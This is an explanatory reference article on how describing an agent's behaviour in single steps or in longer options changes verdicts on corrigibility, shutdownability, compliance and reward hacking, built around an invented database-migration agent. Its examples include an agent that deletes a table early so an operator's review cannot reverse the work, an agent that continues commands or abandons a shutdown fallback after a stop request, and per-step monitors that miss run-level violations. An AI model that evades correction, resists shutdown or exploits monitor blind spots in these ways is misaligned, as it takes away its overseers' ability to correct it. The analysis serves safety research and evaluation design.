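# How the granularity of actions changes judgments of whether an agent is corrigible

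## What are primitive actions, options and corrigibility?

An artificial agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts, usually many times in a row. Anyone describing an agent has to decide how long a stretch of behaviour counts as one action, and this choice is called granularity. For example, an hour of a software agent's work might accurately be described as four hundred commands or as two finished jobs.

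The choice of description is usually a matter of convenience, but it may matter more when people use the description to judge whether an agent is corrigible. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it and does not try to prevent or manipulate that correction. The terms for actions of different lengths come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research.

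### Decisions one step at a time

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks one of the actions available there. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. The chances of each next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything in the past that still matters for the future, and the word "Markov" refers to this requirement.

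The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The example has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

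A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: for each state, it gives the probability of each available action. To compare policies, researchers compute the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the expected (average) result, r₁ is the reward one step from now, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can the robot picks up on its next step counts as 1, and one it picks up two steps after that counts as 0.81. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run.

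This model does not specify how long a step lasts. The can robot's "search" is a single action, although it requires many movements of the wheels, arm and gripper. In the same chapter, an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. A primitive action, or step, is therefore only the smallest choice in a given model, and a finer model of the same robot would divide it further.

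In one of the chapter's exercises, a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Students have to say which level is right and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one. The exercise is about where the agent ends and its environment begins, which is a separate question from how long an action lasts. The two are related in driving, though, because a choice of destination may cover hours and a muscle twitch a fraction of a second.

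### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out to put short and long actions into one model with as little new machinery as possible. Their answer was the option, a course of action with three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which selects the steps while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

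Their example is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door. Its policy π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. Once the option starts, the agent takes a step selected by π and arrives in a new state. In that state, the option ends with probability β, and otherwise π selects another step. When the option ends, the agent chooses again.

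A primitive action is a special case of an option under this definition. For any action a, the corresponding option may start wherever a is available, its policy always selects a, and it always ends after one step. Sutton and colleagues used "option" for both so that a planner could treat a muscle twitch and a journey to a distant city in the same way. In this reference, "option" on its own means an extended course of action, and "primitive action" or "step" means a single-step action.

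Some options need memory because their ending depends on what has happened since they began, not just on the current state. For example, an option that times out after twenty steps requires a count of the steps taken. Sutton and colleagues call such options semi-Markov.

### How the two levels fit together

Suppose an agent may choose only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end before choosing again, an arrangement called call-and-return execution. Sutton and colleagues prove that the agent then faces a semi-Markov decision process, a decision model whose actions can last for different lengths of time. Such a model needs a set of states and a set of actions. For each pair of state and action it also needs an expected discounted reward, and a joint probability for where the action will end and how long it will take. The underlying steps supply all of this. Once an agent has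 started a given option in a given state, the option's own policy and termination condition, together with the environment, fix the odds of everything that happens until it ends. An option that lasts k steps earns

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

and whatever follows it counts at γᵏ of its full value. After a five-step option with γ = 0.9, that is about 0.59.

Earlier work on semi-Markov processes had treated each long action as an indivisible unit. Sutton and colleagues kept the steps inside each option visible, so that one trajectory can be analysed at either level. They tested planning with options in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each primitive action moved the agent one cell in the intended direction two times out of three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Each option took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. The planning method worked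 outwards from the goal in repeated sweeps. Two sweeps with primitive actions gave correct values only to cells within two moves of the goal, while two with the hallway options were enough for the whole grid. But when they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task, because every option ended in a hallway. Unless a set of options also includes the primitive actions, it limits what an agent can do as well as how an observer describes it.

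An agent chooses its next option using a policy over options. The individual steps that result form ordinary step-by-step behaviour, which Sutton and colleagues call the flat policy. The flat policy is usually not Markov, even if every option is. For example, an arm halfway between a table and a shelf may be in exactly the same state whether it is picking an object up or putting it down, but its next movement differs. This matters for judging single steps, because an observer has to know which option is under way to predict the next step.

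Options may also give people a better place to intervene. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that the forces at a robot's joints are hard for a person to interpret, whereas "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" are easy to follow. The survey raises the possibility that people could give corrections at that level. This leaves open whether an agent that accepts correction between options also accepts it between steps.

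### Corrigible and shutdownable

The standard account of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. The paper lists four requirements. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

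To make the problem precise they studied a small part of it, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, and the designer has to find a function that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the pressing about.
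4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from this, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The ban on preventing a button press and the ban on causing one are in tension. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, while too high a score gives it a reason to provoke them into pressing it, perhaps by deliberately doing harm. Soares and colleagues presented the list as a minimum for the button problem and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. Later writers have been less cautious; Nayebi (2026), for example, restates the desiderata as the definition of corrigibility.

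The forum post *Simplifying Corrigibility* uses a narrower concept, which includes only the absence of resistance to shutdown, and treats the other desiderata as separate properties. On this view, building an agent that refuses shutdown is like starting a nuclear war, and a general aversion to drastic, irreversible acts should rule out both. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it is a weak definition, because an agent that never resists its own shutdown would count as corrigible even if it left behind a successor that resists.

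A narrower term, "shutdownable", avoids the difficulty. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses it for agents that shut down when people want them to. The engineering task is to design agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is shutdownable whatever its goals, because it does not know that anyone could turn it off and could do nothing about it. The hard cases are agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) notes that corrigibility in the 2015 sense requires more, such as submitting to modification and repairing safety measures. It adds that what counts as resistance depends partly on human preferences. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating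 its user has resisted, but one that avoids it by doing good work has not.

The ban on causing shutdown is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad also replaces the button with a shutdown request, which may take any form, and requires shutdown only in specified circumstances. The objection is a good reason not to ban every kind of encouragement, since an agent that reports a serious fault in its own work makes a shutdown more likely, and few operators would want it to keep quiet. But the original worry, that an agent might do damage or deceive people to get itself switched off, still stands. This reference therefore keeps both halves of Thornley's condition but replaces the button with Thorstad's broader notion of a request. A "shutdownable"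 agent stops when asked and does not act to prevent or cause the request. A stop request is an instruction from an authorised person to halt, whether or not the agent estimates that carrying on would be better.

"Halt" is less simple than it sounds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is partway through constructing a building when it receives the shutdown signal. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. They conclude that defining safe shutdown is a hard problem.

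### Compliance and reward hacking

Compliance means doing what an instruction asks, within the limits it sets. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) apply the word strictly in *ShutdownMod*, a test of stop requests. They insert a request into the record of a half-finished task and let the agent stop, postpone, refuse or check the sender's signature. They count both postponing and simply issuing the next task command as non-compliance. Compliance with one request is narrower than shutdownability, which also covers what the agent does before any request arrives.

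Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. More formally, the agent does well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a related definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function and its proxy are "hackable" if the proxy ranks some policy above another that is better under the true reward. This definition compares whole policies and leaves open whether a single step can also count as a hack.

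### A database migration

This invented example compares the two levels. A software agent has to move a shop's customer table from an old database server to a new one. It uses twelve commands, which fall into three options. Nobody adds or changes records while the job runs.

| Option | Commands | May start when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the table | 1. Count the old table's rows. 2. Create an empty table on the new server. 3. Copy the rows. 4. Copy the access rights. 5. Compare the row counts. | The old table exists and the new one does not | The two counts match |
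| Switch the application over | 6. Take the shop's application offline. 7. Point its settings at the new table. 8. Bring it back online. | The new table holds every row | The application runs on the new table |
| Delete the old table | 9. List the programs still connected to the old table. 10. Withdraw all access to it. 11. Delete it. 12. Free its disk space. | The application runs on the new table | The disk space is free |

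A decision point is a moment at which, under a given description, the agent chooses what to do next. The migration has twelve decision points when described in steps, one before each command. It has three when described in options, before commands 1, 6 and 9, and the options last five, three and four steps. The moment between commands 2 and 3 is a decision point only on the step description, because on the option description the agent is still in the middle of copying.

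The job has the same value whether we count in steps or in options. Suppose every command succeeds and takes one step, the agent receives a reward of 1 only when command 12 is done, and γ is 0.9. Counted in steps, the value at the start is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Counted in options, the deletion is worth 0.9³ when it begins, and discounting this over the eight steps before it multiplies it by 0.9⁸, which again gives about 0.31. The two values agree because Sutton and colleagues define the value of a policy over options as the value of its flat policy.

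The description therefore changes the number and position of the agent's choices, but not the commands, their order or their total value. Could an observer who looks at twelve decisions reasonably disagree with one who looks at three about whether the agent is shutdownable, complied with its instructions or hacked its reward? If so, which observer should the shop's owner believe on each question?

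## How can the same behaviour pass at one level of description and fail at another?

The two observers of the database migration can agree on everything the agent did and still reach opposite verdicts. Each applies a rule at the points where the agent makes a choice, but those points differ between their two descriptions. The argument and migration examples that follow are this report's own. The parallels come from software verification, where engineers often have to relate coarse and fine descriptions of the same system, and from tests of robots and language-model agents.

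### Verdicts and decision points

Many verdicts on agents have the same form. There is a rule R, and the agent passes if

R(h, c) is true at every decision point,

where h is the history up to that point and c is what the agent chooses there. "After a stop request, choose nothing except halting" is such a rule. An observer who describes the migration in steps checks R twelve times, and one who describes it in options checks it three times.

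An agent can pass all twelve checks on the step description and still fail one of the three on the option description. The three moments occur on both descriptions, but the choices at those moments are different. Before command 6, c is "take the application offline" on the step description and "switch the application over to the new table" on the option description. The shop's owner might allow a short outage but not the switch, or want the switch but forbid any outage during opening hours.

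*Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) describes a similar problem with a digital clock. While tape covers the minutes, the clock follows the rule that each new state shows the next hour. When the tape is removed, a new state begins every minute and the hour usually stays the same, so the rule fails, although the hour display behaves exactly as it did before. The fault lies in the rule, because it refers to the next state, and which state comes next depends on how finely the observer divides time.

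### A stop request in the middle of an option

Suppose the owner sends a stop request just after command 6, which takes the shop's application offline. The agent runs commands 7 and 8, which bring the application back online using the new table, and then halts without touching the old table. The rule is that after a stop request the agent may choose only to halt.

| Description | Decision points after the request | What the agent chooses | Verdict |
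|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Before commands 7, 8 and 9 | Command 7, command 8, halt | Fail |
| Options | Before command 9 | Halt | Pass |

The agent started no new option after the request, but it carried out two more steps. Passing at the level of options therefore doesn't guarantee passing at the level of steps. The reverse inference is safe under this rule, because an agent that halts before command 7 passes at both levels.

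The verdict at the option level also depends on where the designer drew the boundaries between options. If the whole migration were a single option, the agent could run all six remaining commands after the request, including the deletion, and still pass, because it would reach no decision point until the job was over. The owner might well tolerate a delay of two commands but not six, and the rule doesn't account for delay.

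### Permitted commands in a harmful order

Now suppose there is no stop request, but on some days the operator reviews the agent's work at 5 p.m. and can then order it to go back to the old table. The agent knows which days these are. At 3 p.m. on a review day, the application already runs on the new table, and the agent still has to delete the old table and write a summary of the day's changes. Each job takes two hours. The agent has permission for every command in both jobs and may do them in either order. It predicts that the operator will want to go back to the old table, so it does the deletion first. By the 5 p.m. review, the old table no longer exists, so the operator can't have the agent go back to it.

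A judge who checks each command against the agent's permissions passes them all. Another judge, who looks at the choice the agent made at 3 p.m., finds that the operator could still have reversed the migration if the agent had written the summary first, and that the agent deleted first to prevent a reversal. This judge fails the agent, because a corrigible agent does not try to prevent correction.

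In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) formally define a closely related pattern, in which each action in a run is safe given its immediate context, yet the run as a whole violates a safety property. In their example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. Each action is safe on its own, but the sequence is a data leak. They argue that a monitor that evaluates each step independently cannot detect such cases.

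This holds only for a judge with a short memory. A judge who knows everything the agent has read can mark the email as the step at which the leak happens. Similarly, a rule against deleting the old table before the review would catch the migration agent at command 11. Such rules apply to single steps, but writing them requires thinking about whole runs. Skill at judging whole runs also doesn't guarantee skill at judging single steps, or the reverse. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one automated safety judge built on the language model Qwen3-4B was better than the original model at classifying whole runs but worse at classifying single steps.

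In the migration, even a complete record of the day is not enough to identify the evasive agent. Another agent might do its jobs in alphabetical order, with "delete" before "summarise", and leave exactly the same record. The difference shows only across several days, because the evasive agent writes its summary first when there is no review, while the alphabetical agent still starts with the deletion. The evasive agent is guilty of prevention because its order depends on the review. No single run reveals this dependence, which belongs to the agent's policy over options, its plan for different circumstances.

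The requirement that the order of jobs not depend on the review is what computer scientists call a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties of a single run from hyperproperties, which concern a set of runs taken together. The paper's examples include secure information flow, which restricts what someone can learn about secret inputs from a system's visible behaviour.

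An agent can stay within its permissions in every run and still be unacceptable. The permission allows both orders every day, so a review has no effect on which orders are possible. The evasive agent uses only the permitted runs in which deletion comes first on review days and the summary comes first on other days. Within this smaller set, the review determines the order. Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project* explains more generally that narrowing the set of runs a design allows preserves every property of single runs but may destroy a hyperproperty, so an engineer can turn a secure design into an insecure system.

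### One state, two actions

A description in steps can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose the migration agent also has a roll-back option, which takes the application offline, points its settings at the old table and brings it back online. The observer's record of the state shows only whether the application is online and which table its settings name.

When the application is offline and its settings name the old table, an agent that is switching over will next point the settings at the new table. An agent that is rolling back has just changed the settings and will next bring the application online. If the agent switches over and rolls back equally often, the observer sees it change the settings on half of these occasions and bring the application online on the other half. The observer sees the same even split when the application is offline and its settings name the new table,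 so the agent seems to choose at random.

An agent that really did toss a coin would complete only a third of its switch-overs, whereas the real agent completes all of them. Let p be the coin-tossing agent's chance of ending up on the new table when it is offline with the old settings, and q its chance when it is offline with the new ones. Then p = q/2 and q = 1/2 + p/2, which gives p = 1/3. If the real agent looks erratic to an observer, that is because the record is incomplete.

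This is why the flat policy is usually not Markov. Sutton and colleagues point out that even two Markov options run in sequence generally form a longer option that is not Markov, because the agent chooses differently before and after the first option ends.

If each option is Markov, adding the name of the current option to the state makes the behaviour regular again. Lamport makes a similar repair for another clock, whose minutes change slightly before the hour. It goes from 7:59 to 7:00 and then to 8:00, so 7:00 may mean seven o'clock or that the clock is halfway through changing to eight. To write a correct rule, Lamport adds a hidden variable that is true while the hour is changing.

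However, an observer who is free to invent hidden options after the fact can make any sequence of steps, including a refusal to stop, look consistent. An option explains a puzzling step well only if there is independent evidence that the agent was following it, such as a plan it recorded beforehand or its behaviour in other runs.

### The unit changes the rate

The choice of unit also changes the measured failure rate. A test might have 20 runs, each with 50 commands grouped into five options. If the agent issues exactly one forbidden command in ten of the runs and none in the rest, it fails on 1% of commands, 10% of options and 50% of runs.

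| Unit | Total | Number containing a forbidden command | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Option | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Run | 20 | 10 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. The developer could advertise that 99% of the agent's commands follow the rules, and a critic could reply that the agent breaks them in half of its runs. A reader who knows only one rate cannot work out the others, because they depend on how the violations cluster. If all ten forbidden commands fell within one option of one run, the rates would be 1% of commands, 1% of options and 5% of runs.

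A robot's run can break a safety limit even when almost all of its time steps stay within that limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In simulated kitchen tasks, the contact force went over a limit of 200 newtons in 40.3% of runs. But in the median run with such a breach, the force was over the limit for only 1.6% of the time steps, which last a twentieth of a second each. Counting only breaches that lasted at least two steps removed 30% of the force violations in the kitchen tasks and 64% of those in a set of tabletop tasks. It also changed which model was safest in several comparisons.

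Some breaches last longer. When a robot in the kitchen tasks pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres out of place, the object usually stayed there, and the median run with such a breach was in violation for 19.6% of its steps. A rate per step mixes how often something goes wrong with how long the result lasts, so one push can count about twelve times as much as one hard knock, whichever does more damage.

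Violation rates per action are also hard to compare when runs differ in length. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with and without software that blocks forbidden actions. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory used as one of the tests, a mistake in the order of actions can end the run at once. Agents without the software often made this mistake and took only 220 actions in 20 runs, while agents with it took 625. A rate per action would have compared short, failed runs with long ones, so Zhao and colleagues used the share of runs with a violation, which fell from 70% to 0% with the software. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where runs are limited to 15 steps and the agents took similar numbers of actions, the rate per action and the share of runs led to the same conclusion.

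Counting by run can also mislead. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule at each command, about 40% of its 50-command runs will contain a violation, and about 87% of its 200-command runs will. An agent given longer jobs therefore looks worse than one given shorter jobs, even if both have the same chance of breaking a rule at each command.

The number of actions also depends on what the agent decides to attempt. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which agents move files and must leave locked ones alone. If an agent rarely tries to move anything, its rate per attempt is based on very few cases. The researchers therefore also counted every file at every turn as an opportunity. On this count, agents that reasoned in writing before acting moved locked files less often than other agents but unlocked files more often, so inactivity does not explain their good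 record.

An average over many runs can hide a few very bad ones. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents to play a survival game without committing forbidden acts, such as killing harmless animals. They found no difference between several training methods in the trade-off between average score and average number of violations. They then matched agents by average score and compared the worst tenth of each agent's runs, with a limit of one violation per run. In those runs, agents that had learned to respect the limit in each run averaged 1.04 violations, agents trained with a limit on the average number averaged 1.14, and agents trained with a fixed penalty per violation averaged 2.20.

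Mathematically, the difference is whether a designer averages the runs before or after judging them. Let G be the score and violations in one run, and let u be a function that rates that result. Averaging first gives u(E[G]), while judging each run first gives E[u(G)]. The two are equal if u only adds up score and penalties, but they can differ if u contains a limit. For example, suppose one agent commits a single violation in each of ten runs, and another commits ten violations in one run and none in the rest. Both average one violation per run, so both meet a limit of one if the designer averages first. If the designer judges each run separately, only the second agent breaks that limit. With a limit of zero per run, the first agent fails in ten runs and the second in one.

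Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, define the "unsafe action rate" as the percentage of runs that contain at least one unsafe action, not the percentage of actions that are unsafe. They gave agents written instructions for harmless tasks and then made harmful requests. Of the 151 runs that were safe without the instructions, 50 became unsafe with them, and in 24 of those 50 the agent never achieved the harmful goal. Counting only completed harmful goals would have missed nearly half of the new violations.

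### When the levels agree

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets three criteria for abstractions, the simplified models that agents use for learning and planning. They should still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. A set of options could meet all three and still hide a violation, so a good coarse description may not preserve the verdict reached at a finer level.

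The simplest way to make the levels agree is to require a rule to hold at every step of every option. Each command in the migration belongs to exactly one option, so all the options pass if and only if all the commands do. "No command except halting may follow a stop request" is a rule of this kind, and the agent that runs commands 7 and 8 breaks it under either description. The rates still differ because the levels have different numbers of units. However, the observer has to see the steps inside each option, and the option description no longer adds anything to the verdict.

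Another approach is to avoid rules about what comes next. Lamport corrects the rule for the first clock by allowing the hour to stay the same from one state to the next. Repeating a state then makes no difference to whether a behaviour satisfies the rule, a property called invariance under stuttering. In *Stuttering Steps*, Lamport compares this to filming a system with a faster camera. Each state fills more frames, but the video still shows the same system and should meet the same specification. In Merz (2026), *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance*, two infinite sequences are equivalent if they differ only by finite repetitions of their elements, as when one endlessly repeats "abbccca" and the other "aaaabc". Merz cites a result by Peled and Wilke that, in a standard logic for reasoning about time, any requirement that is invariant under stuttering can be stated without the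 operator "next".

This is not quite enough for options, because an option description leaves frames out. Lamport requires a valid video to show every state the system reaches in at least one frame. An observer who looks at the migration only before commands 1, 6 and 9 never sees the application offline with a stop request waiting. The rule "the application's settings never change after a stop request" does not contain the word "next", but the agent still wrongly passes it, because the request first appears in this observer's record before command 9, when the settings have already changed. For the levels to agree, the coarse record must also include every event the rule mentions, in the right order. Here a log with the times of the request and the settings change would be enough.

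Order is harder to record when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent backs up the shop's data and another switches the application over. In one set-up they have to take turns, and in the other they can work simultaneously. If the observer treats each job as a single indivisible action, both set-ups produce the same two possible records: backup then switch, or switch then backup. If the observer divides the backup into two commands, the records can differ, because only the simultaneous set-up allows the switch to fall between them. The conference paper *Equivalence notions for concurrent systems and refinement of actions* shows that systems that are equivalent by the usual definitions may no longer be equivalent once their actions are divided in this way. Systems with the same causal relations between events remain equivalent. A list of a team's finished jobs in order of completion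 is therefore a poor basis for judging the agents' individual steps.

A designer can also change the options without changing the rule. If every option ends as soon as a stop request arrives, both descriptions have a decision point at that moment, and an agent that continues to command 7 has made a new choice under both.

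## What happens when a stop request arrives in the middle of an option?

In call-and-return execution, which Klissarov and colleagues describe as the most widely used arrangement, the agent cannot change course until its current option ends, a limitation they call "commitment". A stop request that arrives before then has to wait, unless the operator can halt the agent from outside.

Alternatively, the agent can check every k steps whether to replace the current option. Setting k to the option's full length gives call-and-return, and setting it to 1 makes the agent reconsider at every step. Klissarov and colleagues present k as a trade-off between responsiveness and the amount of computation, because choosing an option may require a long planning calculation or a language model's written reasoning. Frequent checks can also undermine options the agent is still learning, because the agent may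 learn to end each one after a single step.

Neither drawback is a good reason to delay responding to a stop request. Checking whether one has arrived takes almost no computing, and a designer could have the agent check at every step while reconsidering its choice of option every fifty steps.

### How long the request has to wait

The waiting times here are this report's own calculations. Suppose every option lasts exactly d steps and a request is equally likely to arrive during any of them. If it arrives during the first step, the agent takes another d − 1 steps before it can respond. If it arrives during the last step, the agent takes none. The average wait is therefore

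(d − 1)/2

steps. With 50-step options, the agent takes 24.5 more steps on average and 49 at worst. If it looks for requests every ten steps, the average falls to 4.5 and the worst case to 9.

When options differ in length, a long one is more likely to be under way when the request arrives, simply because it takes up more steps. Let p(d) be the share of options that last d steps, and E[d] the average length. Options of length d then take up a share d·p(d)/E[d] of all steps, and a request that arrives during one of them waits (d − 1)/2 steps on average. Multiplying these two quantities and adding up over all lengths gives an average wait of

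(E[d²]/E[d] − 1)/2

steps. If half of the options last 2 steps and half last 98, the average length is still 50, but E[d²] is 4,804 and the average wait is about 47.5 steps. That is almost twice the wait with options that always last 50 steps, because 98% of all steps now belong to the long options. An operator who wants quick responses should therefore worry about the longest options more than the average one.

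Time limits cap how long a stop request has to wait for an option to end. Klissarov and colleagues describe JARVIS-1, an agent for the game Minecraft in which a language model plans a sequence of options. Each option ends when it reaches its goal, when it runs out of steps, or early if the game signals an error. A stop request is not a game error, so the agent would need a separate condition to end an option early in response to one.

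In the database migration, the three options last five, three and four commands, so the agent runs 1.6 further commands on average before it responds to a request. If the whole migration were one option, the average would be 5.5. However, copying the rows might take two hours and every other command a few seconds. A request at a random moment would then almost always arrive during the copying, and the agent would take about an hour to respond even if it checked for requests after every command. Shorter options would not reduce this delay, so the designer would have to divide the copying itself into smaller steps, for example by copying a thousand rows at a time.

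### Options that are dangerous to leave half done

In the migration, the best response to a stop request depends on how far the agent has got, so a faster response is not always safer.

| Last command completed | What an immediate halt leaves behind | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Create an empty table on the new server | An unused empty table | Halt at once |
| 6. Take the shop's application offline | A shop that cannot trade | Bring the application back online, then halt |
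| 10. Withdraw all access to the old table | A complete old table that nobody can open | Halt at once and report the lock |

After command 6, the application's settings still point to the old table, so one command would end the outage. The agent in the earlier example instead used two commands to finish the switch-over, which left the owner with a change that the stop request may have been meant to prevent.

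OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two invitations when someone turns it off. The document recommends that agents prepare a fallback procedure in advance. In this case, a script that is already running could tell the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. OpenAI acknowledges that such procedures become harder to maintain as agents' tasks grow more complex, and that some would need a capable agent, perhaps a separate one, to carry them out. It adds that a shutdown may occasionally do more harm than good, as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

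Preparing the fallback in advance also makes it easier to check whether the agent complied. An agent that decides for itself, after the request, whether halting would be dangerous can use that judgment as an excuse to carry on. If the designer has already specified that the only permitted command after command 6 is to bring the application back online, an observer need only check the agent's next command, and can count the delay as one command.

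A halt can also cause trouble when someone restarts the agent. The copying option can start only if the new table does not exist, so after a halt at command 2 the agent cannot start it again until someone removes the empty table. A halt at command 3 is worse because the new table then holds every row. The switch-over option requires only that, so a restarted agent could move the shop to the new table without having copied the access rights. These starting conditions are safe only if every option runs to its end. Sutton and colleagues consider it natural for a Markov option to be able to start in any state where it might continue. If the copying option worked this way, the agent could resume where it had stopped.

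### Switching for the agent's own gain

Sutton and colleagues also studied agents that leave options early, which they called "interruption". But their agents leave because something else looks better to them. This report calls that switching, to distinguish it from obeying a stop request.

Suppose an agent follows a policy over options μ and is in the middle of option o. Let h be everything that has happened since the option began, and s the present state. The agent can estimate two values: Qμ(h, o), the value of finishing the option and then following μ, and Vμ(s), the value of choosing a new option now according to μ. The interruption theorem concerns a new policy, μ′, which is the same as μ except that the agent may leave an option whenever

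Qμ(h, o) < Vμ(s).

The theorem states that μ′ is at least as good as μ from every state, and strictly better from any state where the agent has some chance of leaving an option early.

To prove this, Sutton and colleagues first allow early exits from only one option, after which the agent returns to μ. If the agent doesn't exit early, nothing changes. If it does, its reward up to that point is the same as under μ. From there it expects Vμ(s) if it leaves and Qμ(h, o) if it stays. It leaves only when Vμ(s) is larger, so allowing early exits from one option can't lower the expected total. The same reasoning applies to each later option and, in the limit, to a policy that always allows early exits.

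They demonstrated the effect in a navigation task. The agent moved in steps of 0.01 across a two-dimensional space with seven landmarks. Each landmark had an option that took the agent straight to it from anywhere within a certain distance. Every step carried the same penalty, so the best policy was the fastest.

| Policy | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Best policy that runs every option to its end | 600 |
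| The same policy with switching | 474 |
| Best possible policy using single steps | 425 |

With switching, the agent cut the corners near the landmarks and made up 126 of the 175 steps it had lost by using options. In another task, the agent had to move a weight from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the weight to a complete stop at position 1, and another took it on to position 2. Running both options to the end took more than 200 steps, while switching before the weight had stopped took 121. Wan, Naik and Sutton later proved the same theorem for agents that maximise their average reward per step, in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021).

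These results do not show that an agent will obey a stop request. The condition for leaving an option depends only on the agent's own estimates, under which halting is usually the worse choice. With the migration's reward of 1 at command 12 and γ = 0.9, carrying on after command 6 is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If halting is worth 0, an agent that applies the switching rule carries on. It may apply the rule at every step and still never halt, because having an opportunity to stop does not give it a reason to.

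Switching can undo a shutdown that has already begun. Suppose the fallback is an option with two commands: bring the application back online, then halt. Once the application is online, finishing the fallback is worth 0 to the agent. Going back to the migration would take seven more commands and is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the rule allows the agent to abandon the fallback halfway through. To prevent this, the designer has to exempt the fallback from switching. The theorem still holds with this exemption, because it permits early exits wherever its condition is met but does not require them.

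### Learning from interruptions

In these examples the agent's estimates were fixed, but an agent that is still learning may change its behaviour because people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns a higher reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. This gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort boxes, although the designer never wanted to discourage fetching. An agent might learn to disable its stop button for the same reason.

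Their remedy is to make the interruption a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function I, which gives the probability, after any history, that an interruption should take place;
- a number θ between 0 and 1, which limits how often the agent actually obeys;
- an interruption policy, which the agent follows while it is interrupted.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θI and its ordinary policy otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong liken the scheme to an option. The function I resembles an initiation set. The interruption policy can be anything from stopping all movement to stepping back from a cliff, so it could include the fallback that brings the shop back online.

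θ starts below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it, but it has to rise towards 1 as training goes on. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still have about a 7% chance per step of disregarding a valid request after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this chance in proportion. Because the agent draws again at every step, a request that it disregards will probably take effect a step later, but an interruption already in progress can also lapse for a step. Until θ is very close to 1, such an agent is not shutdownable in the sense of stopping when asked.

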